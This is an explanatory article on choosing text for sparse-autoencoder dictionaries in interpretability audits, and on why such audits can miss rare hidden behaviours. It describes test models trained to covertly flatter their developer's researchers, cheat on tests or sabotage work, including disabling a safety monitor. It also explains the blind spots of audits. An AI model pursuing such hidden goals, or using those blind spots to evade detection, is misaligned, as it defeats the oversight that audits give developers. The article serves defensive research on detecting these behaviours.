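# Choosing activation datasets for interpretability audits when the dangerous inputs are unknown

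## Where does an interpretability audit depend on chosen text?

An interpretability audit is a search inside an AI model for goals or behaviours that its developers did not intend and may not have noticed. The model is usually a large language model, which reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Ordinary testing covers only the model's answers. Auditors also examine the numbers the model computes while producing them, because a hidden goal may leave a trace there even when the answers look harmless. At least one large developer does this before releasing a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work on Claude Opus 4.6 found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic also reports that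 its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions, and that its internal states mark those actions as transgressive at the time.

An auditor who has a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, must still choose text to run through the model before reading its activations. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token of text, and it exists only while the model is processing that text. Web pages are varied and easy to collect, while chat logs are closer to how people use the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes test models that were deliberately trained to have known hidden behaviours, so that researchers could score auditing methods. Some of them give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everybody else normally. An auditor who suspects nothing has no reason to include a conversation in which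 the user mentions working at Anthropic.

### What a dictionary is

Raw activations are hard to read, because a single position in the list (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. A dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a set of directions, called features, such that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them:

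x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here x is the activation. Each vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector with as many entries as x, scaled to length one. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token, and is zero or positive. The offset b is the same for every token, and shorter accounts omit it. The sum runs over all the features in the dictionary, but nearly all of them contribute zero on any one token.

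The standard way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. Its encoder computes fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where the list of weights wᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned separately for each feature. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the matching direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

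L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ]

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the right-hand side of the earlier formula. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and those in x̂. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. The penalty's weight is λ, and a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features on each input.

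*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An auditor hopes for readouts like the one for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", where the most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for names of landmarks.

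The loss is an average over activations from whatever text the researchers supplied, and nothing else in the formula represents danger, importance or how people will use the model.

### Training text, labelling text and audit prompts

Text enters an audit at three separate points, and the auditor can choose badly at any of them.

Training text is the text whose activations the dictionary learns from, as distinct from the model's own training data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from the Pile, a large public collection of many smaller datasets. The choice of text affects which features form. Among the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues compared, one trained on news headlines has features for protests and "how to" questions, one trained on speeches in the US Congress has features for postal reform and North Dakota, and one trained on general text has features for the Byzantine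 Empire and the symptoms of meningitis. If the training text contains no Anthropic researcher asking for feedback, a feature for that situation would not lower the loss, so none forms. Even a few examples may not be enough, since whether a concept gets its own feature depends on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still express it through "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", but an auditor would then have to notice an odd combination of ordinary features.

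Training does not name the features, so researchers describe each one by searching a body of text, the labelling text, for the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20 passages for a feature. People cannot read the passages for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, the model receives some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and describes what the strong ones share. A model can then mark further texts for that concept, and the description is scored by how well those marks agree with the feature's actual values. If the labelling text lacks the revealing passages, the feature still exists but gets a misleading label. A feature for "Anthropic researcher wants an opinion" might be labelled "polite request for comments",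 and an auditor scanning the labels for trouble would pass over it.

Audit prompts are the inputs on which the auditor finally runs the model and reads its features or answers. A dictionary may contain the right feature with the right label, but the auditor will miss it if none of these prompts activate it.

### How a label can depend on the text searched

The clearest demonstration of the labelling problem is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which predates the use of sparse autoencoders on large language models. The researchers ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They kept one final-layer activation of 768 numbers for each sentence, and looked at the ten sentences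 with the highest values for a given neuron.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. On the novels, they showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An auditor who had seen only one of these datasets could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

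Neuron 221 was not unusual, since a typical neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. But the figure was about the same, 82%, for directions that the researchers had picked at random. A coherent set of top-scoring sentences was therefore poor evidence that the model used that direction.

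Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where the four sources occupy regions distinct enough for a simple linear classifier to tell them apart with high accuracy. The top ten sentences for any direction come from the edge of the region searched. They usually have something in common, because sentences that lie close together tend to resemble each other. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that their colleagues did not. Some directions did keep a meaning across all four sources. Within a single source, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs. The trend was steady in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would give. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

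The BERT result concerned neurons and random directions, with one activation per sentence. Dictionary features do better. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features matched their descriptions more specifically than randomly chosen neurons did. Researchers have also moved to broader text. In response to the BERT result, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile and notes that each set of examples spans at least two of the Pile's component datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. It says the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in specific contexts. That case matters to an auditor because a behaviour with a trigger, an input pattern that switches it on, is by design confined to specific contexts. A mixed corpus helps only if it includes those contexts.

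Bricken and colleagues recommend checking that a feature's description holds up on diverse data, including artificial examples written to test it. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that activated on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It also activated on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. These tests changed the label from something like "typo" to "error in code", but someone had to think of each input to try. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature activates reliably on all the text that fits its label, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias.

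### What happens when the audit prompts are generic

*AuditBench* tests the last of the three choices fairly directly. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator, itself a language model, a tool that used a ready-made dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter model they had altered. The tool ran the altered model on 50 generic investigation prompts, discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, and reported the 50 strongest features at each remaining token. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, neither this tool nor any other that examines the model's internals helped, but making the model write the user's side of a conversation did. It produced users who said they were from Anthropic, and the investigator followed that lead to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

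One likely reason the dictionary failed is that the generic prompts mentioned no Anthropic researcher, but the comparison does not separate this cause from others, since the dictionary tool gave little benefit across the benchmark. Sometimes the tool reported the relevant feature and the investigator did not use it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the tool reported a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

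Another test model, which is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, is a counterexample. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, because features for AI governance and for criticism of government showed up on the generic prompts. So a hidden behaviour can leave traces on inputs that don't trigger it, at least in a model just trained on 40,000 machine-written documents about that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely.

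Newer methods still need text, but they change which text matters. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This removes the need for labelling text, but the method still learns from activations on some text, and the auditor still chooses the prompts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers can study them directly. If that is right, auditors no longer need training text, but the labelling problem seen with BERT remains. Much of the work on dictionaries took place at Anthropic, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team there is moving away from fully decomposing models and towards monitoring them and investigating particular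 incidents, which come with their own text.

### Audits and red-teaming

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviours in a model by any available means, including red-teaming and reading the model's features. Red-teaming means writing inputs meant to make a model misbehave, in order to find faults before release. Much of it is now automated. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

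The audit has to support a conclusion about how a model is likely to behave, which is harder than finding a bad output. Anthropic uses its existing models to write research code and monitor other AI agents, and it cites its audits as evidence that those models are unlikely to sabotage the work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such audits can detect sabotage. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A red-teaming agent used about 700 seed instructions (short starting points for a conversation) to produce about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours, although the agent's summaries and scores had revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

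The saboteur models behaved almost normally on most work unrelated to Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that they would be hard to tell from benign models without relevant data. Realistic coding tasks were relevant, and the agent happened to be able to produce them. One transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor is enough to show sabotage, but even two thousand clean transcripts don't rule out sabotage on other inputs. Likewise, a feature that did not activate on the chosen text may still activate on other text.

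Dictionaries seemed to offer a way past this limit. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. When the concept is already known, simpler tools tend to do better. On 113 classification tasks that they cite, classifiers using dictionary features did not beat those using the raw activations. A dictionary's value to an auditor therefore depends largely on whether it finds concepts the auditor did not think to look for.

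One objection to interpretability audits is that they are circular, because an auditor must guess which text will bring out a hidden behaviour, and a red-teamer must make the same guess to write a prompt that triggers it. Red-teaming would find the fault without a dictionary if the guess were right, and neither method would find it otherwise.

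## Why does a dictionary miss what its training text seldom contains?

A dictionary tends to miss what is rare in its training text because its loss is averaged over that text. The circularity objection depends on this tendency.

### What one feature is worth

Suppose a concept is present in a fraction p of the training tokens. Where it is present, it adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that no existing feature covers. Without a feature for it, the reconstruction leaves that vector out, and the squared error on those tokens is higher by a². With a feature of strength f in the right direction, the cost becomes (a − f)² + λf, which is the remaining error plus the sparsity penalty. For a concept stronger than λ/2, the best strength is f = a − λ/2, and the cost falls to λa − λ²/4. The saving on each token that contains the concept is therefore

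Δ = a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)²

On all other tokens the feature is zero and changes nothing, so it lowers the average loss by pΔ.

A dictionary has a fixed number of features. A rare concept gets one only if pΔ, its frequency times the gain from representing it when it occurs, exceeds the gain from the least useful existing feature. Δ grows roughly with the square of the concept's strength, a, so strong concepts have an advantage, but this seldom makes up for a frequency thousands of times lower.

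In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) calculate the loss for a whole dictionary, assuming that each slot serves one concept and that the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other. The total loss is Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, nᵢ is the number of slots given to it, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss on it. If every concept is either present or absent, each needs only one slot, and the best dictionary with N slots covers the N most common concepts.

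Many concepts are more complex, and a common one can take up several slots. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle and found that dozens of features could keep dividing it into finer arcs, each lowering the loss slightly. In their simulation of a large dictionary, one very common concept of this kind took most of the slots, and 100 million slots covered only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this badly. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped lowering the loss.

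### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor needs a feature for "an Anthropic researcher is asking for feedback". If the concept is present in one training token in 100 million (p = 10⁻⁸) and the feature reduces the loss by Δ = 1 each time, it lowers the average loss by 10⁻⁸. The same slot could instead refine a concept present in one token in a thousand, for instance by splitting a feature for Python code in two. Even if that reduces the loss by only 10⁻³ each time, it lowers the average loss by 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times as much.

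Suppose the auditor replaces 1% of the training text with conversations between the model and AI researchers, and the concept is present in 1% of those tokens. Its frequency p in the whole mix rises to about 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. The refinement still gains about 10⁻⁶, so learning the rare concept now gains 100 times more. If the added text is about biological weapons instead, p stays at about 10⁻⁸ and the refinement still gains more. The concept may even be slightly less likely to be learned, because the new text adds other concepts that compete for slots.

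The guess does not have to be precise, because text on roughly the right subject could be enough. In this example the rare concept breaks even at p = 10⁻⁶, and the added text would bring it to that frequency if only one in every 10,000 of the added tokens contained the concept.

### What Anthropic measured in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a feature for it. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), favouring those with an unambiguous one-word name. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt ending in the concept and took the five strongest features on the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

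Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely or never did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across the four categories. In all three dictionaries, this frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of "alive" features, which are those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last two columns below are calculated from the published dictionary sizes and shares of dead features.

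| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One divided by the number alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They extrapolated that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, some 80 times as many as their largest had. The invented concept above, seen once in 100 million tokens, would need roughly 100 million. Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some fairly ordinary knowledge. It had features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

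This is good evidence that frequency matters, though it is a correlation and concerns names, whereas a hidden goal has no single word to search for. The word counts were also rough, since a search for "lead" finds more than the metal. The most important caveat for auditors is that the dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's own. Concepts rare in one were rare in the other, so features could be missing because the model represents them weakly (a small a) as well as because they seldom appear in the dictionary's training text (a small p). Adding text to the dictionary's training data raises p, but it can't strengthen the model's representation.

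A feature for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually not activate in a sample of 10 million, so some of the features counted as dead may have been rare ones of the kind an auditor wants.

Artificial data avoids the problem of two correlated frequencies, because researchers choose the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 slots. When all the directions were equally common, the best of four SAE designs recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, the same design recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The other three designs recovered 7–9%, but this is weak evidence about the effect of rarity, because they also recovered almost nothing when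 all directions were equally common.

Slots were not scarce in that experiment, so competition for them cannot fully explain the missing features. The training data may also have contained too few examples of the rarest directions for the dictionary to learn them. In real dictionaries, however, slots are scarce. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes dictionaries for language models as always having fewer slots than the unknown number of true features. An auditor would not notice the missing features from the usual quality score, the share of variance explained. All four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance on the uneven data, even those that missed more than nine-tenths of the features.

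### Why more of the same text is a poor remedy

Since p is a fraction, doubling the web text doubles the occurrences of the rare concept and of everything it competes with. The average loss stays the same, and so does the dictionary that minimises it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. As the data grows, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations and one trained on all of them converge to the same features. The proof assumes, among other things, that only one set of features minimises the loss and that training finds it.

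The experiments covered three language models and four SAE designs, comparing SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens of web text with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, but the individual features needed far more text to settle. A feature counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder weights both pointed in similar directions to those of a single reference feature (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For one dictionary of about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the share recovered was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a larger dictionary of the standard design, it rose from 28% to 47%.

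So more text helps by making the features more reproducible. But Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement with a dictionary trained on more of the same web text, and did not test whether concepts rare in that text gained features. Five hundred million tokens would contain the invented concept about five times. Earlier work they cite also found that dictionaries trained on the same text from different random starting points learn substantially different features, so some of the disagreement may have little to do with data.

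A dictionary with more features, trained on more text, would eventually capture rare concepts, but training it would take far more computation. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training text, the amount of text required grows in proportion to the number of features. Computation grows with the product of the two. On these assumptions, capturing concepts ten times rarer takes ten times the features and ten times the text, or about a hundred times the computation.

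Changing the mix is cheaper, and it does change what a dictionary learns. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under idealised conditions a dictionary with m features recovers concept i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the concepts that rank below the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary's size. This is a guarantee for common concepts, and rarer ones may still get features, as happened in their simulations. They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five different collections of text, using embeddings, which summarise a whole passage in one list of numbers. Between 26% and 59% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another, and a feature was likelier to match if it was common in both collections. The core of a dictionary is therefore fairly stable,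 while a large part depends on the text.

Ghosh and colleagues changed the mix of training activations without choosing a particular subject. Instead of sampling at random, they kept activations that were far from those already selected. The resulting features had descriptions that scored better in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse. For Gemma-2-2B, the selected activations were 19–29% larger on average, so the method favours unusual activations that are also large, which a dangerous concept may not produce.

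### Features on inputs outside the training text

A dictionary still gives a readout for an input unlike anything in its training text, because the encoder can process any activation, but the readout may not be useful. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this using an image model's embeddings of photographs of ten kinds of object. They removed every picture of tench, a freshwater fish, trained dictionaries on the rest, and then checked how well features could pick out tench pictures.

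The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of selected pictures that show a tench) with recall (the share of tench pictures selected) and has a maximum of 1. In one SAE design, a single feature scored 0.98 when the training data included tench. When it didn't, the best combination of features learned from other objects scored 0.80. In the standard design, removing tench lowered the best combination's score from 0.87 to 0.74. At 0.74, 94% of the pictures it selected still showed a tench, but it found only 61% of the tench pictures. Performance on the other nine classes barely changed.

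A concept that never appeared in training can thus leave a recognisable pattern across existing features. This is encouraging for audits, but the researchers used labelled tench pictures to find the right combination of features, and an auditor who has never thought of the concept has no labels for it. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the raw embeddings, so a subtler concept might be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective gives no explicit guarantee about how features behave outside the training distribution.

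### Missing, split and absorbed features

An auditor may fail to find a feature for a concept for several reasons, and adding text does not fix all of them. The dictionary may have no such feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from bird photographs, where very few birds had purple underparts and the dictionary learned no feature for them. A broader feature may still respond to the concept, as a London feature might respond to an obscure borough, but the auditor cannot tell from that feature which borough it was.

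Splitting happens when several narrow features replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. The narrow features together still cover the concept, but an auditor looking for one strong "deception" feature might overlook a dozen weak-looking narrow ones.

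Absorption leaves a broad feature in the dictionary, but the feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Consider a feature for words that begin with "s" and a narrower one for the fragment "st". On the word "stone", activating both incurs two sparsity penalties, or uses two of the K places in designs that allow only K active features. If the narrow feature's direction already includes some of the broad one's, the dictionary can reconstruct the activation nearly as well with the narrow feature alone, so the broad feature stays inactive. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the main "s" feature missed 682 tokens beginning with that letter. On 306 of them an "st" feature was active instead, and that feature also responded to the fragment "estanding". A "lying" feature with a similar gap could pass every test the auditor thought to run and still miss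 the lies that matter.

Fragments and holes in features both come largely from the pressure for sparsity. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg increased the size of their dictionaries, the feature for words beginning with "a" first got worse and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. Ghosh and colleagues found that more text did not consistently reduce absorption. An auditor who sees either problem should therefore try a different sparsity setting or a larger dictionary before collecting more data.

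### What remains in the raw activation

A model's activations can contain a concept that the dictionary has no feature for. If no combination of features expresses the concept either, it ends up in the reconstruction error x − x̂, which an auditor who reads only features discards. In the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a simple linear classifier on the raw embeddings reached an F1 of about 0.998, against 0.897 and 0.752 for the best feature combinations in the two SAE designs. The comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on the class labels and tested on the same images.

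In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in the language model Gemma 2. They tested how well its activations indicated whether a question could be answered from the passage before it. On the kind of question used for training, a linear classifier on the raw activations was about 90% accurate, and the best single features about 80%. Both were erratic on other kinds of question. The dictionary contained good features for some of these, but a search using the original questions had missed them. So a feature can seem to be missing because the auditor searched with the wrong examples. The classifier also needs labelled examples, which an auditor can supply only for a concept they already suspect.

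## Does adding text on a suspected subject bring out the missing features?

If a dictionary misses a concept because its training text seldom contains it, adding text on that subject should help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a test of this idea on the subject of biological weapons. Researchers found few features specific to the subject in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in their 34-million-feature dictionary. The most relevant features were broader and concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

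The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. This time, the features that best predicted whether a prompt was harmful were about specific aspects of biological weapons.

Anthropic presents this as a possible solution to what it calls the "feature coverage" problem, that learning every feature in a layer might take more computation than training the model itself. The team asks readers to treat the result like preliminary findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and doesn't report how many specific features there were before and after. Still, the change is what we would expect from the frequency argument. It was also an easy case, because biological weapons are a well-known danger and nobody had hidden what Claude knew about them.

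### Did the added text improve detection?

In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether the features help detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, some using feature strengths and others using raw activations. They trained the classifiers on machine-written prompts, then tested them on several other machine-written sets and one set written by people.

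Adding biology text to the dictionary's training text improved the results on every test set except the human-written one, which is probably the closest to real use. For Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations also did slightly better than features on the human-written set. The added text was synthetic, so some of the benefit may be specific to machine-written prompts. The researchers usually read a prompt by taking the highest value each feature reached anywhere in it, and they suspect that this overfits to synthetic text. It worked best on the synthetic sets, but reading only the last token worked better on the human-written set.

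Features did best on a set of prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. On this set, the classifier using features reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. This area is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The dictionary for this test was trained on a mix with 90% biology text. But the test compares features with raw activations, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the added text.

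Other researchers have mostly found the opposite when the test data differ from the training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) altered the test data for eight tasks. For example, they trained classifiers to recognise English sentences that mention a living room, then tested them in another language. Classifiers using dictionary features often did worse on the altered data than those using raw activations. However, the dictionaries were general-purpose, with no added text on the subject of the task.

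Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried adding such text to improve detection of harmful intent in prompts containing jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get past a model's refusals. They tested classifiers on jailbreaks not seen in training. A classifier on raw activations was nearly perfect, while one using about 20 dictionary features was clearly worse. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap. The researchers then added the classifiers' training prompts to the dictionary's training data, varying how often they repeated them, but this made no significant difference.

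Added text helped with biological weapons but not with harmful intent. The amount may be part of the reason, since the classifiers' training set had only about 4,000 prompts and any effect had to stand out from the noise in dictionary training. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. The classifier could be combining many concepts, in which case more text would not produce a single feature for harmful intent. Harmful intent also lacks the distinctive vocabulary of biological weapons, since people can express it on any subject in any words. A hidden goal is probably more like harmful intent in this respect, so the success with biological weapons may not carry over to hidden goals.

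In the follow-up on biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the classifiers using features or raw activations. They did not investigate why, but they suggest that the sparsity penalty makes every feature a little too weak, so part of each feature stays in the error. (In the single-feature calculation above, the shortfall was λ/2.) If so, the error might not contain any concept that the dictionary missed, and an auditor couldn't tell from the classifier's score whether it did.

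### Chosen text brings its own accidents

Bricken and colleagues noticed that the classifier for biological weapons had also learned an unintended association. It treated a feature that activates on requests for academic publication formatting as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. In three of the synthetic sets, the feature was active on 10–15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. The correlation was real in that text, but it isn't evidence about danger in general, since someone with harmful intentions can make the same formatting requests.

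When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, it did worse on most of the synthetic sets but no differently on the human-written set. This suggests that those synthetic sets shared the same accidental pattern. Good scores on several test sets are therefore weak evidence if the same process generated all of them. The classifier on raw activations had learned the same shortcut, and requests for academic formatting misled it as well. The dictionary therefore revealed a problem that was already in the text.

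Dictionary features similarly helped Smith and colleagues notice irrelevant formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which came from different datasets. Some prompts ended in brackets, for example. The team corrected these differences before comparing the methods. Dictionaries are useful for finding such problems, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover them too.

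The accident that affected a classifier in those cases can also affect the dictionary itself. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning by training a dictionary on 1,000 machine-written solutions that had earned a high reward during a model's training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. Some features separated the two groups clearly, but most of the separation reflected whether a solution was complete. 99% of the high-reward solutions presented a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Three crude cues (length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer) separated the groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70.

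A general dictionary for the same model didn't separate the groups at all, so the features came from training on the chosen text. The study is small, with single training runs, and the researchers measured the separation on the same solutions they had used to train the dictionary and pick the features. It still shows how an auditor who collects examples of "deception" could end up with features for whatever else those examples share.

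The format of the added text can matter as well as its subject. Chat models learn from conversations with labels that mark the human's and the assistant's turns. Bricken and colleagues found that good results require the text for both the dictionary and the classifier to include those labels if the model's training data did, and to omit them if it did not. An auditor who adds news articles about a danger may therefore learn less about how the model handles that danger in conversation.

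### Fine-tuning, starting afresh, or learning from errors

An auditor with a general dictionary and a small collection of text on one subject can fine-tune the dictionary, which means continuing its training on the new text, or train a small dictionary on the new text alone. The auditor can also train a small dictionary on the general one's errors, so that it learns only what the general dictionary fails to reconstruct. The hope is that the general dictionary will handle ordinary things, such as recognising a verb, so the small one can learn the subject.

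A comparison on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, used collections of 1 million to 10 million tokens from textbooks in subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics. The two small dictionaries had one-eighth as many features as the general one. Reconstruction was measured by replacing the model's activations with each dictionary's version of them and checking how well the model still predicted the textbook. The fine-tuned dictionary and the small one trained directly on the text performed slightly better than the others.

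Fine-tuning hardly changed the features, although an auditor going by that measure would choose it. The features pointed in nearly the same directions as before, activated about as often on web text, and had nearly the same top passages, so an auditor reading their labels would find nothing new. The improvement seems to have come from shifting every existing feature slightly towards the subject.

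The error-trained dictionary's features were much rarer on web text and less similar to anything in the general dictionary. They also seemed more specific to the subject. Two people rated how closely 100 random features from each of the small dictionaries related to mathematics, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They gave the error-trained features higher scores, and biology gave a similar result. The ranking is tentative because the scores were subjective and covered only one model and a handful of school subjects. The warning about fine-tuning is still useful because most later studies report reconstruction as their main result.

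### Starting from a few examples

An auditor may have only a few examples of the thing they suspect. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) expand a small seed text by searching a large general corpus for similar passages, then fine-tune a general dictionary on what they find. For physics, a seed of 9,200 tokens grew to 13.9 million.

Finding text by matching words worked reasonably well on text like the seed, but much worse on physics text in another format. Finding it by meaning, with embeddings, worked better on both. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on similar text but harmed them elsewhere, probably because the dictionary was learning the seed's template.

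To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly pushes the model to predict. Together, these lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers after fine-tuning on the retrieved text than after fine-tuning on general web text. This seems to conflict with the textbook comparison, which also used Gemma 2B, but the two used different measures. A feature could shift enough to change its top ten tokens while still activating on much the same passages.

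Their practical test used a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. It had learned to rely on gender because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The researchers removed the features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring of these four groups was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with one specialised from five example biographies. Much of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the features, which brought accuracy to 89.0% and 89.5% respectively.

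Five examples is very few, which is encouraging for audits. But the researchers knew which kind of text mattered, and they used labelled biographies to find the features that carried gender. They list dependence on the seed as a limitation, since an unrepresentative seed could produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts. The search also needs a corpus that contains the relevant passages. If a behaviour's trigger never appears on the web, retrieval will find only text that resembles the trigger.

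Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. They replaced the ordinary average with a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations:

L(t) = (1/t) · log( average of exp(t · Lᵢ) )

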